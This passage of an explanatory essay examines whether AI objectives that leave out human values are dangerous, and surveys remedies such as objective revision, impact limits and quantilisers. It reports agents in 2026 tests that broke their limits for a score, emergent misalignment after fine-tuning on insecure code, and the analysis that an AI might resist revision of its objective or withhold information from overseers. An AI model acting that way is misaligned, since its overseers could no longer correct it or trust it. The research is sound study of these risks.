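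Hanson set out a fuller objection in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), a response to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book about superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his summary, Yudkowsky and Soares argue in part that we can predict little about what a mind will want in new circumstances from how it was trained. They add that minds that are joyful or embody anything valuable are rare, and conclude that future AIs will probably embody little value. Hanson objects that this argument would prove too much, because it would apply equally to human descendants whom selection or training had changed.

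Some people told him that AI might change faster, or that human desires are less pliable. He replied that culture can also change values quickly and makes people quite pliable. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares treat cultural change as minor compared with genetic change.

Hanson's objection is strong against anyone who fears AI for this reason but doesn't fear distant human descendants. It is weaker against Yudkowsky's 2009 essay, which covers any future that fails to inherit human values in enough detail. Descendants who still disliked monotony and enjoyed their lives would keep the values in Yudkowsky's examples, even if much else had changed. But Hanson is right that having human ancestors doesn't guarantee this, and Yudkowsky's argument needs some account of how much change is too much.

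He also doubts three specific claims: that joy is rare among possible minds, that training predicts nothing about later behaviour, and that people can influence a mind only early on. If training does predict later behaviour and people can keep correcting an AI for a long time, its goals are less likely to omit something critical. If joy is common, less may be lost when something is omitted, because even an AI with alien goals might fill the future with something good. How good that future would be depends again on how values are combined. If they are added, joy without novelty or real achievement still counts for a lot, but if they are multiplied, it counts for nothing because the missing values make the total zero.

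Readers of a later repost of Hanson's essay argued about the book's claim that nobody could have predicted the human taste for ice cream or artificial sweeteners from natural selection. Falk Lieder thought such tastes were predictable, because evolution gives animals crude detectors for things that help them survive, and new stimuli can trigger those detectors. Erich Grunewald agreed that this reasoning works for simple cases but doubted it could have predicted poetry, chess or monasteries. Those are also closer to what people fear an optimiser would omit.

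Another argument against fragility is that human values were once simpler, or at least took simpler forms. Early people needed food, protection and mates. Once those needs are mostly met, the desire for food becomes elaborate tastes, fighting gives way to competition for many kinds of status, and care for relatives grows into arguments about the moral claims of strangers and animals. If chance and local custom shaped many of these refinements, an objective that left some of them out might not lose anything very important. People with different refinements have also lived good lives, which would be surprising if changing any detail ruined everything.

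This is a good reply to the claim that *every* value is critical, which Yudkowsky doesn't make. It also gives a reason to worry about missing values, because if values keep diversifying as people grow richer, a list that seems complete today could leave out much of what later generations care about. Many values have also survived the changes so far. As far as anyone can tell, hunter-gatherers liked happiness, meaning and company much as people do now. No society has lost its dislike of monotony, or kept functioning after everyone in it stopped having experiences, so we can't test Yudkowsky's most extreme cases against history.

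## Relying on a model to supply the values left unstated

An AI trained on human writing may link values in ways that don't depend on how societies work. If it has absorbed human values as a package, people could give it a short instruction and rely on it to supply the values they left unstated. It would then be disposed to protect liberty whether or not liberty helped it reach its target, so it would keep doing so when machines became cheaper than workers.

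### Consulting a philosopher

In the comments on *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, Armstrong challenged PhilosophyTutor to define liberty in code. PhilosophyTutor replied that people able to build a strong AI by brute force could instead have it simulate the brain of a reasonably intelligent first-year philosophy student. They could then tell the AI to avoid any action that the simulated student considered an offence against liberty.

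Armstrong had met many first-year philosophy students and was uncomfortable relying on one. His more serious objection was that nearly the whole problem lay in the words "tell", "thinks" and "offend". PhilosophyTutor then suggested that the AI instead consult an uploaded scholar who knew Kant and Mill. Armstrong thought it was probably feasible to make the AI follow the scholar's advice, but very hard to define an acceptable way of asking for it. An optimiser can choose how to describe its plan so as to get a particular answer, so a marketing world could win the scholar's approval as it could any other inspector's.

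Even if the model's advice were good, Armstrong's point about motivation would still apply, because an AI can understand a value without being motivated to protect it. A confidence trickster needs to understand trust well, and an AI that understood liberty perfectly might use that knowledge only to predict how people would react to losing it.

Another commenter doubted that the gap between understanding and action could grow very wide. Software had steadily improved at doing what people meant, the commenter argued, so it would be odd if a future program were superhuman at understanding people but worse than all its predecessors at doing what they wanted. Someone replied that the simplest mathematical models of intelligent agents maximise expected utility and contain nothing about peace, freedom or love. Neither had a general-purpose AI to test this on in 2014.

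### What GPT-4 changed

By 2023 there was something closer to a model that could supply unstated values. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, should make some well-known pessimists more hopeful. He meant Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. Many readers thought he was accusing the three of predicting that AI would never understand human values, but he explicitly denied making that accusation.

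Barnett's argument depends on distinguishing understanding from *value identification*. An AI that understands human values may be useless as a guide to them, because it could lie or stay silent. People have solved value identification when they can consult a function about any outcome and get a reliable answer. Barnett thought GPT-4 was well on the way to providing a function about as good as an ordinary person's judgement, since it answered ethical questions sensibly and generally did what users intended. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about maximising human value.

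He also argued that MIRI had expected this function to be hard to obtain. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the cartoon in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. The first difficulty Soares named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett did not expect AI systems in the near future to fail dramatically at such a task. He restated his point a year later, saying that language models usually follow instructions as the user meant them and do not take them literally to a disastrous extreme.

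If he is right, nobody has to write out the full list of values. An instruction like "make the town richer, but only in ways the model predicts people would approve of" can be short because the model contains the list.

In the comments on Barnett's essay, Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a superintelligence to predict people's judgements well. He thinks the hard part is getting values into an AI's preferences, and that their complexity makes this harder still. He compared progress in prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The bearings might be a real part of the machine if anyone could build it, but they don't bring it much closer.

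One commenter remarked that "phone a random number and ask whoever answers what is good" is also a short instruction. Others thought the comparison unfair because a stranger would be slow, less intelligent than the AI and poorly informed about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of that AI and share its knowledge. This answers the worry that the adviser would be incompetent, but the AI could still search for plans that its built-in adviser overrates, as the language models did in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment.

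Another reply was that as an AI's knowledge of the world improves, human values become easier to specify in terms of that knowledge, but so does every other goal. The outcome therefore depends on whether training is more likely to produce the intended goal than a different one that leads to the same behaviour during training. An AI with some other long-term goal might behave well simply to get through training.

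Some commenters thought the pessimists were assuming too much. One asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 predicts human preferences without sharing them. Developers can change how a model behaves, for instance by making it less sycophantic, and this commenter considered that real evidence that they can control its motives.

The commenter VojtaKovarik took a middle position that seems the most useful. VojtaKovarik wrote that current language models do care about people's preferences, but that safety requires powerful AIs to care *robustly*. This means they must not also care about conflicting things, such as accurate prediction for its own sake, and their concern must extend correctly to new situations and survive much stronger optimisation.

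In test incidents during 2026, AI agents broke limits they had been given while pursuing a score. The incidents show that an agent can understand its instructions and still disobey them when that would earn a high score. The limits were part of the instructions, so these are not examples of an optimiser sacrificing an *unspecified* value. They also can't show how often agents would do this in ordinary use.

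### Training on insecure code

Some of the best evidence that values are linked inside models comes from training a model to behave badly. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a small set of new examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw.

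They then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with programming. On a selected set of these, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The misaligned answers included a claim that AIs should enslave humans and dangerous suggestions to a bored user. The rate was lower on a wider set of questions, and even the worst-affected models often answered normally.

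Control experiments helped narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect, so further training on programming alone can't explain it. The effect also didn't appear when the assistant supplied insecure code to users who said they needed it for a computer security class. The code was just as unsafe, but supplying it was an honest answer to a reasonable request. The model seems to have learned something from the assistant's apparent willingness to harm an unsuspecting user.

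Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, review later research that supports this explanation. One theory is that a language model learns to imitate many characters, or *personas*, from its training text, and that later training selects one as the assistant. Wang and colleagues (2025) found patterns of internal activity corresponding to toxic personas. When they strengthened these patterns, the model misbehaved on a wide range of tasks.

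The damage is partly reversible. Training on bad advice suppresses internal features associated with a helpful assistant, and Tom Dupré la Tour, a researcher at OpenAI, found that reactivating them could restore good behaviour. The damage may also be preventable through *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell a model to misbehave during training, making it less likely to misbehave later without that instruction. The security-class examples probably worked in a similar way, since the request made the unsafe code acceptable.

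Personas may not be the whole explanation. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on people's answers to chemistry questions, using either the answers readers had rated highest or those they had rated lowest. Both datasets made the models broadly more misaligned, though the low-rated answers had a larger effect. Good chemistry answers seem unlikely to suggest a malicious character, so fine-tuning may have overwritten some of the models' earlier safety training.

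The effect is also uneven. Zhang and colleagues report that a single fine-tuned model's harmlessness scores could range from 73 on one question to a near-perfect 99 on another. So the traits are linked, but they don't all fail at once.

### How linked traits fail

PhilosophyTutor could cite this as evidence that good traits are linked. If teaching a model one bad habit can worsen its behaviour generally, teaching it a good one might improve its behaviour generally. Armstrong could reply that the same link lets a small mistake in training destroy values that nobody was trying to change.

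Which of them to encourage more depends on the kind of link. Suppose a model has ten good traits and each has a 5% chance of failing.

| How the traits fail | Expected share of traits that survive | Chance that all ten survive |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 95% | 60% |
| All together, from one shared cause | 95% | 95% |
| Any one failure destroys the rest | 60% | 60% |

If each of the ten values is critical in Yudkowsky's sense, a shared cause of failure helps, because it concentrates the failures in a few cases and leaves the other cases intact. It does not change the expected share of values kept. But if one failure spreads to the other traits, that share falls by more than a third, and the chance of keeping all ten values is no better than with independent traits.

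The experiment with insecure code looks more like the last row, because the training examples targeted one habit and the damage spread beyond it. But the damage was much milder than a complete loss, and repairs may spread too.

### Training a model to be good

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether improvements spread. They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about irreversible harm and openness to correction. They generated realistic conversations in twelve areas, such as law, education and medicine, and rewarded a model for showing the traits. These conversations made up 5% of the training data. They compared this model with one that received the same amount of training on ordinary data alone.

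The trained model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations of safety and helpful behaviour, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and so were three declines. It improved on 14 of the 16 evaluations that used data from real users, but the average gain on those 16 was only 3.6 points. It did at least as well as the comparison model on tests of science, mathematics and programming, so there was no sign that the added traits had reduced its ability.

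In a stricter test, the extra conversations were all about health. Training on them still improved the model's results on 17 of 19 evaluations, including ones unrelated to health, such as those on deception and cheating at programming. For instance, its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

The conversations covered a single subject, but they could still reward honesty, caution and concern for the user. A model that learns to be honest about medicine and is then honest about code has applied one value in a new setting. A model relied on to supply liberty when its instruction mentions only wealth must do more, because it has to add a different value.

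Another of their experiments comes closer to testing a short list. They kept the same conversations but rewarded the model only for being helpful and following instructions. On ten representative evaluations, this produced no significant improvement over the ordinary model, whereas rewarding the fifteen traits significantly improved results on seven. Rewarding helpfulness didn't produce the other good traits here, just as rewarding users' approval hadn't in the GPT-4o update. The ordinary model had presumably already had plenty of training in helpfulness, which may have left little more to gain.

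One drawback was that the model trained on the fifteen traits refused more requests in everyday conversations, 2.7% compared with 1.5% for the ordinary model. Refusals rose more on the safety evaluations, where refusing is often the right response. The extra refusals don't explain the main result, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the comparison included only questions that both models had answered.

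Before training anything, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models released over several generations to see whether models that did well on one safety evaluation also did well on others. The average rank correlation between two evaluations was 0.107. That is more than chance would produce, but far below the correlations of 0.6 or more found across countries among basic goods such as nutrition and shelter. Some groups of evaluations were much more strongly correlated than the average.

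### Values that pull against each other

People expect a good assistant to be honest, fair and cautious, so it isn't surprising that training can improve these traits together. Other values conflict even in a decent person. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranges basic human values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. For example, security and conformity are neighbours, and both lie roughly opposite self-direction, the value closest to liberty.

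A model that has learned values from people may have learned these conflicts too. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses *steering*, which changes a model's internal activity to make its answers express a chosen value more or less strongly. Steering towards one value also moves the answers towards related values and away from opposing ones. If a capable optimiser used these learned relationships to fill in the values its instructions left out, a request for a secure society could bring more conformity and less liberty. Nobody would have explicitly chosen that trade-off, though it would reflect how people's values tend to be related.

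Listing both values may not solve this. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) describes attempts to steer models towards two values at once. When the two were opposed, one tended to dominate, as conformity did over hedonism, for example. In tests with five values, strongly promoting universalism (concern for all people and for nature) could reduce conformity even when the researchers were trying to increase both.

The side effects also depend on the steering method. *Steering Geometry* (2026) compares methods that moved the chosen value about equally well, so checking only that value would have shown little difference between them. But some methods preserved the relationships between values that Schwartz's theory predicts, while others shifted related values unpredictably.

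In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) try to measure such side effects. They had models judge actions in realistic situations before and after an attempt to change one value, and calculated how closely all ten of Schwartz's values shifted together. They call this coordinated movement a tax whether its results are good or bad, because it reduces the developer's control over the result. PhilosophyTutor would presumably welcome a high tax if every value moved in the right direction.

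In the experiments with prompts, which showed the model a few examples of the desired judgements, the overall measure was between 0.09 and 0.15. This must exclude each value's perfect correlation with itself, since including those would make the measure at least 1. The formula then implies that the typical correlation between the shifts in two different values was only about 0.03 to 0.05, so prompting seems to have moved the values almost independently. Training, which alters the model itself as prompting does not, might produce stronger links.

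All these studies measure what models write or how they judge described situations, and none observes an optimiser with the power to change a society.

### A constitution for Claude

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, deliberately relies on a model's judgement to cover what its instructions leave out. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) describes guiding a model either through clear rules and decision procedures or by cultivating good values and judgement. Anthropic mostly prefers the second approach, partly because no set of rules anticipates every situation, but it keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as on helping to make weapons that could cause mass casualties. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was moving away from training the model on a simple list of principles.

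Another of its reasons, similar to the lesson from insecure code, is that an apparently harmless rule could affect Claude's behaviour in unrelated situations. Suppose developers train Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this does the person no good. Claude might learn to do just that, but it might also learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person.

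Anthropic's constitution relies on the model's judgement, but it still runs to about 30,000 words, many of which explain Anthropic's reasons and how to weigh competing considerations. Anthropic evidently expects the model to fill gaps, but not to work out everything people value from a sentence or two.

Even a document of that length doesn't explicitly name human rights. Yuval Shany's *In Claude We Trust?* (2026) examines what is missing as a result and what this could mean in surveillance or armed conflict. A defender could answer, along the lines of PhilosophyTutor's argument, that a model trained on human writing has already learned about human rights, and that a general concern for people should lead it to respect them. This is plausible in ordinary cases, but an explicit list of rights would matter most when someone offers the model a good reason to set one aside. It would also give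 people outside the company a standard to hold the model to.

There is some evidence that the approach works. According to Semafor's *Anthropic's AI 'constitution' shows early promise in regulating models' behavior, researchers say* (2026), researchers divided the constitution into 205 rules and found that newer models trained on it were much less likely to break them than older ones. The newer models probably differed in other ways too, so the constitution may not account for all of the improvement. A test based on the constitution's rules also can't show whether the models supply values that the constitution omits.

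Models may not need to supply all the unstated values. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that safety depends mainly on an AI's motivation to reject opportunities for rogue behaviour, and much less on whether it wants the same long-term future as people. An AI with a poor understanding of friendship would do limited harm if it reliably refused to deceive people or take power from them, because they could notice what was missing and object. Developers would then have far fewer values to get right, but safety would depend on those few. Experiments that trained models to write insecure code suggest that training on something apparently unrelated could weaken them.

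## Objectives that allow for missing values

Nobody can be sure that a list of human values is complete. If leaving one out could be disastrous, people need objectives that are safe to pursue even when the list is incomplete.

### A longer list

Listing more values in the objective helps. In the recommender example, people gain from each attribute that designers add, but less each time, so designers might think they can stop once they have listed the main values.

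Whether they can depends on what happens to people as an unlisted value runs out. The table gives the total value to people in the recommender example and in the earlier resource example. In the resource example, an optimiser divides 20 units of a resource among four features, and each feature is worth the logarithm of its share.

| Features listed | Recommender | Logarithms, omitted features get 0.01 each | Logarithms, omitted features get 0.0001 each |
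|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −10.8 | −24.6 |
| 2 | 14.1 | −4.6 | −13.8 |
| 3 | 17.3 | 1.1 | −3.5 |
| 4 | 20 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

In the last column, listing the fourth feature adds about 10 units of value, nearly as much as listing the second did. Lowering the floor by another factor of a hundred increases the loss from the one remaining omission by 4.6 units, and this loss grows without limit as the floor falls. A list that leaves out only one feature may therefore still be terrible if people can't do without that feature.

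Setting a minimum for each value is more forgiving than giving it a weight. If an optimiser maximises two of the four features but must leave at least one unit for each of the others, the total is 4.4, which is much closer to the best possible 6.4 than to −13.8, even though one unit is only a fifth of an equal share. But designers still have to know which features need a minimum.

### Leaving everything else alone

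An optimiser could instead be required not to change anything missing from its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse this remedy in the model they used to show that incomplete objectives do harm. They keep the compactness condition and also assume that people's utility is concave and the resource constraint is convex, which rules out increasing returns.

In this version, the robot must keep every unlisted attribute at its starting level. Its objective is people's own utility function with those attributes held fixed. Any increase in the objective is then a real gain, because the attributes it omits have not changed.

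Holding the unlisted attributes constant works well only when the objective lists something worth giving up. In the recommender example, revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. If the objective lists revenue and engagement, the two frozen attributes take up 98 of the 100 units in the budget, so the system can't improve on its starting point and does nothing. If the objective lists revenue and diversity instead, the system moves both to 5, and the total across all four attributes rises from 16 to 18.

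It is harder for the robot to protect attributes nobody has named. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe attempts to do this by limiting changes to the world as a whole. For example, Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed in 2017 to penalise an AI for how much the likely state of the world differs from what it would have been without the AI. This method needs no list of values, but it needs a way to measure the difference. A measure that counted every physical detail equally would protect the wrong things, because closing a school changes fewer details than a sandstorm does.

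Freezing unlisted values also stops them from improving. A government told to cut crime without affecting anything else couldn't use schools to do it, because schools also prevent disease. Forbidding only harmful changes would fix this, but someone would then have to decide which changes are harmful.

### Revising the objective along the way

People can also correct an objective while the optimiser is pursuing it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version, the human looks at the world at regular intervals, then gives the robot a new objective, keeps the old one or switches the robot off.

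Without further assumptions, this guarantees nothing. Between two checks, the robot could raise a listed attribute slightly while destroying a huge amount of an unlisted one, and its score would still go up. People can be sure of not losing only if they switch it off at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is *efficient*, meaning it gives up an unlisted attribute only as far as this helps raise a listed one. People should then list the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is roughly the utility they get from the next unit of resources. An efficient robot can then only move resources from uses people care about less to uses they care about more, so near the current state, any increase in its score also increases their utility.

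In the recommender, revenue and engagement start with the highest sensitivity. Suppose the system raises them by lowering only diversity. When revenue, engagement and diversity all reach about 4.1, the total is 19.4. Their sensitivities are now equal, and the guarantee no longer holds beyond this point. If the objective includes only two of these three values, the system could keep lowering the third, although people would rather it lowered well-being.

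The guarantee also limits the robot's speed. Suppose the system instead takes equally from diversity and well-being, and raises revenue and engagement from 1 to 7 each at a steady pace over a year. After nine months the total is 19.9, close to its peak of 20, but after twelve it is back at its starting value of 16. Designers who checked every three months could stop the system in time, but those who checked once a year would see no change in the total and might conclude that the system had done no harm.

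Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. At each step, people list only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds all the others constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this leads to the best feasible state. In the recommender, people could first list revenue and diversity, which would both move to 5. They could then list engagement and well-being, which would also move to 5, so the system would reach the best feasible total, 20, in two steps.

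The result is impressive for such short lists, but it depends on the assumptions of both methods. It also requires people to rank attributes, including well-being, by how much a little more of each would matter. Well-being is hard to measure, but people don't need to measure it precisely. For example, users could tell without a formal test that the GPT-4o update was flattering them.

Revision is less useful when the damage is permanent. Romania's repeal of its abortion ban, for example, could not help the women who had already died. One commenter on *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* suggested that an AI should prefer reversible actions. That would help if people could reliably tell which actions are reversible.

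The robot must also let people revise its objective, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say has to be ensured separately. This may become harder if people lose their influence over institutions that no longer need their work. They could then see exactly which values the objective lacks but be unable to add them.

### Contracts with gaps

Employers and customers face a similar problem whenever they hire someone. A *complete contingent contract* would state what the worker receives for every possible action in every possible circumstance, but hardly any real contract comes close to this.

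In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) compare the reasons contracts are incomplete with the reasons AI objectives are. The parties may not foresee a circumstance, a clause may cost too much to draft, or a court may be unable to check whether a party complied. The parties may also leave a gap deliberately because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. Designers who intend to revise an AI's objective do much the same.

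Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model leaves out the compensation that renegotiation can require. A worker can refuse to change a contract without compensation, and the old contract determines how much to demand. An AI able to resist changes to its objective might similarly have to be "bought out", as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield put it. Suppose the recommender has reached the point where all four attributes equal 5. Its score is 10, and it would reach 14.1 if left alone. Judged by its current objective, accepting a revision that keeps the attributes at 5 means giving up 4.1 units, so it would have a reason to resist unless the new arrangement credited it with at least that much.

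An AI that expects a revision may also withhold information that would prompt one. Similarly, economists have found that an employee has less reason to learn about a decision if the boss can use the findings to overrule the employee, so a boss who stays uninformed may get a better-informed employee. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers of a strategic AI could face a trade-off between giving people the information they need for oversight and getting good performance.

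They also see a possible advantage in an AI's willingness to ask for human input, which would be evidence of good alignment if human correction hindered a badly aligned AI more than a well-aligned one. Employers can similarly learn something about applicants from a qualification that is harder for less able people to obtain. This works only if the badly aligned AI wouldn't find it worthwhile to ask anyway, and with high enough stakes it probably would.

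Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main point is that contracts between people work because law and custom fill the gaps in them. A contract to deliver a sofa need not forbid the driver to cross the customer's flower beds. The driver knows this is unacceptable, and if he does it anyway, the customer can complain, refuse to hire him again or take him to court. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI systems that fill gaps in their instructions as people do.

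A language model may already know most of these unwritten terms, but knowing them was not the only thing that kept the driver off the flower beds. He perhaps also has a conscience and a reputation to protect. An optimiser that maximises deliveries has neither unless someone supplies a substitute. This is one reason short instructions work so well between people, and why that success is weak evidence that they would work for an optimiser.

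### Searching less hard

Another approach keeps the incomplete objective but does not look for the highest score. In a note added later to *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, Armstrong preferred a commenter's idea to his own limited search. The commenter, Lumifer, suggested looking through the worlds one by one and taking the first acceptable one.

In Armstrong's illustration, people who draw $10^{101}$ worlds and choose the highest-scoring one have a 1 in $10^{19}$ chance of getting a siren or marketing world. If they instead take the first world that passes, the chance is 1 in $10^{20}$. More importantly, they no longer need to know how common either kind of world is before deciding when to stop, and looking longer doesn't increase the danger.

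Taking the first acceptable world fails if bad worlds that pass the inspection are common or are shown first. One commenter pointed out that a world run by an AI with slightly wrong values could look as good as a siren world, and that such AIs are probably more common than AIs with the right values. Another asked what would happen if a malicious AI chose the order in which people saw the worlds. Armstrong agreed that people would then be in at least as much trouble as if they had maximised, since the first acceptable world would be one the AI had designed to pass.

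This dependence is explicit in Jessica Taylor's *quantiliser*. It starts with a distribution of ordinary plans, such as those people would plausibly carry out, ranks them by the objective, and picks at random from some top fraction, say the best 1%.

Suppose there are a million ordinary plans and 100 of them, or 1 in 10,000, are disastrous for reasons that the objective doesn't capture. The best 1% contains 10,000 plans. Even if all 100 disastrous plans are among them, the quantiliser has a 1% chance of picking one. In general, if a proportion $p$ of ordinary plans is disastrous and the quantiliser picks from the best fraction $q$, the risk is at most $p/q$. This limit holds even if nobody knows what makes the plans disastrous or how to recognise them.

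The next table shows how much we give up for this safety. Scores are in standard deviations above the average, on the assumption that the scores of ordinary plans follow a bell curve.

| Plans the quantiliser picks from | Highest possible risk of disaster | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.01% | 0 |
| Best 10% | 0.1% | 1.8 |
| Best 1% | 1% | 2.7 |
| Best 0.1% | 10% | 3.4 |
| Best 0.01% | 100% | 4.0 |

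An optimiser that took the best of a million plans would score about 4.9 on average, but nothing would limit the risk of harm. Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proves that when people know only how much hidden harm ordinary plans cause on average, no other rule with the same guaranteed limit on expected harm achieves a higher expected score than a quantilizer.

In the 2014 dispute, a quantiliser would suit PhilosophyTutor fairly well, because it limits the optimiser to the kinds of plan people have experience of, where values that usually go together can be expected to do so. The earlier search through a million orchard worlds found one with about 9.9 loads of bananas and almost no apples. A quantiliser picking from the best 1% of the same worlds would get 6.6 loads of bananas and 3 of apples on average. It would get apples even though nobody listed them, because most fertile orchards in the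 example grow both.

By the same reasoning, a quantiliser protects only what ordinary plans protect. Suppose one in fifty ordinary plans for shortening hospital waiting times neglects patients who need follow-up appointments. If the quantiliser picks from the best 1% of plans, the formula's upper limit on the risk of neglect is 200%, so it guarantees nothing. Risk also accumulates over repeated decisions. If each has a 1% chance of disaster, a hundred independent decisions have a 63% chance of at least one. A quantiliser may also be unable to do a task that hardly any ordinary plan could accomplish, such as curing a disease that has defeated every researcher, unless it picks from a fraction of plans so small that the guarantee is worthless.

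### Being unsure what people value

By 2019 Armstrong thought the problem came more from what the optimiser didn't know than from optimising itself. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) imagines a robot that can move one square left or right each turn. One of two squares gives it a reward for every turn it spends there, but the robot is unsure which.

Suppose the robot thinks the left square is 55% likely to be the correct one, has 100 turns and can't find out more. Ignoring travel time, staying on the left gives an expected reward of 55, while dividing the turns equally gives 50. So the robot should spend all its time on the left square and none on the other, which is almost as likely to be correct. This is the best the robot can do, even though it looks like a typical case of Goodhart's law.

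Armstrong argues that people dislike this kind of result because they know things about their values that they haven't told the robot, such as that returns diminish. If the value of time on the correct square is the square root of the number of turns spent there, the robot does best by spending about 60 turns on the left and 40 on the right. It is still maximising, but it no longer abandons the less likely value.

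Diminishing returns are one of four explanations he gives for the fear of Goodhart's law. The others are that the optimiser may use only the most likely reward function, that it may assign the true one a low probability, and that the true one may be harder to increase than the alternatives. All four concern facts that designers could include in the objective.

*All I know is Goodhart* examines what people can infer from only expecting Goodhart's law to apply. Suppose an AI's objective counts pieces of metal, but people want nails. Another possible goal is twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails. The objective is the average of these two goals, so someone who thought each was equally likely to be the true goal should be happy to maximise it. People worry because they know nobody would want the second goal.

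That knowledge can be put into symbols. Let $V$ be the objective, $U$ what people really value and $W = U - V$ whatever the objective misses. To expect a strong form of Goodhart's law is to expect that maximising $V$ will leave $U$ lower than some default policy would. It follows that

$$W_{\text{default}} - W_{\text{max}} > V_{\text{max}} - V_{\text{default}} \ge 0$$

where each term is an expected value. The neglected part must fall by more than the objective rises. An AI that accepted this would prefer the default to maximising $V$, even if it knew nothing else about $W$. The inequality doesn't tell it what to do instead.

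Uncertainty about which features matter can protect values well when returns diminish steeply. The earlier optimiser divides 20 units among four features with logarithmic returns. If it treats two of them as certain to matter and assigns each of the others a 10% chance of mattering, it will give 9.1 units to each of the first two and 0.9 to each of the others. If all four do matter, people get a total value of 4.2, compared with −13.8 when the optimiser left the doubtful features with 0.0001 units each. Even a 1% chance raises the total to about zero.

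If the value of each feature instead equals its share, an optimiser that assigns a 99% probability to the other two features mattering will still allocate nothing to them. As before, though, this does not make people worse off.

This remedy can't protect a value that is missing from the optimiser's set of possible values, since the optimiser effectively gives that value a probability of zero. Designers could program it to treat any feature of the present world as possibly important, but it would then tend to avoid changing anything. They would be back to limiting its impact, and would again have to decide which changes count.

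Uncertainty has the further advantage of giving an optimiser a reason to accept corrections without being compensated for them. An optimiser that is sure of its objective does worse by that objective if it accepts a correction, whereas an uncertain one may learn from the correction what people want. This reason lasts at least until the optimiser believes it has nothing left to learn.

A reader of *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* later asked Armstrong whether he now saw siren worlds as a reason to model uncertainty and preferences carefully rather than a reason not to optimise. He largely agreed but added that "some anti-optimising pressure might still be useful". That seems right, because the model of people's uncertainty will have gaps too.

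### "Doing the wrong thing less effectively"

One commenter in the 2014 thread was horrified by these remedies, or at least by Armstrong's. The commenter objected that if people know their specification is missing something important, the proposal amounts to "doing the wrong thing less effectively".

The objection has some force. Lowering the standard doesn't make a bad goal good, and a search that settles for less of the target doesn't automatically provide more of anything else. Optimising less can also miss real improvements. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* notes that under a bell curve, fewer than 1% of outcomes at least four standard deviations above the average are also at least five above. An extreme value or an extreme error is therefore very rare, and the highest scores mostly combine moderately large amounts of both. If the objective's errors follow this pattern, searching harder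 keeps finding better outcomes, and a quantiliser gives them up.

But "less effectively" is often misleading, because it suggests that the optimiser does the same harm on a smaller scale. In the recommender, optimising the incomplete objective helps people until the target reaches 71% of its maximum, and harms them only over the remaining 29%. The commenter would be right if people had started at the best feasible state.

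The commenter mocked the idea of settling for a good-enough plan "when we take over the world". This is a fair criticism of a system that accepts any plan above a certain score, since a plan to take over the world might pass. A quantiliser is less exposed to this criticism because it limits how unusual the plan is as well as how high it scores. Very few ordinary plans involve taking over the world, so it would seldom choose one.

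The objection applies least to the remedies that change the objective. People who revise an incomplete list of values are trying to do the right thing, and an optimiser that allows for uncertainty may pursue its best estimate of people's values as effectively as it can. If that estimate is badly wrong, the optimiser will be effective at doing the wrong thing.

### Hiding half the list

All these remedies would be easier to judge if people knew how much an optimiser typically sacrifices, and another commenter on *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* proposed a way to find out. The commenter thought Armstrong needed to show both that any list of criteria would probably miss something important and that most worlds meeting the list would lack whatever it missed. They accepted the first claim but didn't see why the second should hold in general. They suggested that, once the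 technology existed, people should give an AI only half of their criteria and count how often its results also met the hidden half.

Armstrong replied that his claim was about the worlds that score highest on the list, not about most of the worlds that meet it. The test therefore has to examine the worlds the optimiser chooses. It should also use many different halves of the list, because some values depend on others. With ten criteria, there are 252 ways to choose five.

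The examples in the earlier sections show what the results might look like. The recommender would fail completely, because optimising for any of the six possible pairs leaves the hidden pair at zero. The sheltered orchard would do better. Suppose people want at least two loads of each fruit. An optimiser told to grow bananas also grows three loads of apples, so it meets the hidden criterion. One told to grow apples covers all ten hectares with apple trees and grows no bananas, so it fails. The difference between the two cases also shows that the bananas depend on the apple trees but not the reverse. Once the optimiser can build the wall, it no longer needs the apple trees and fails both times.

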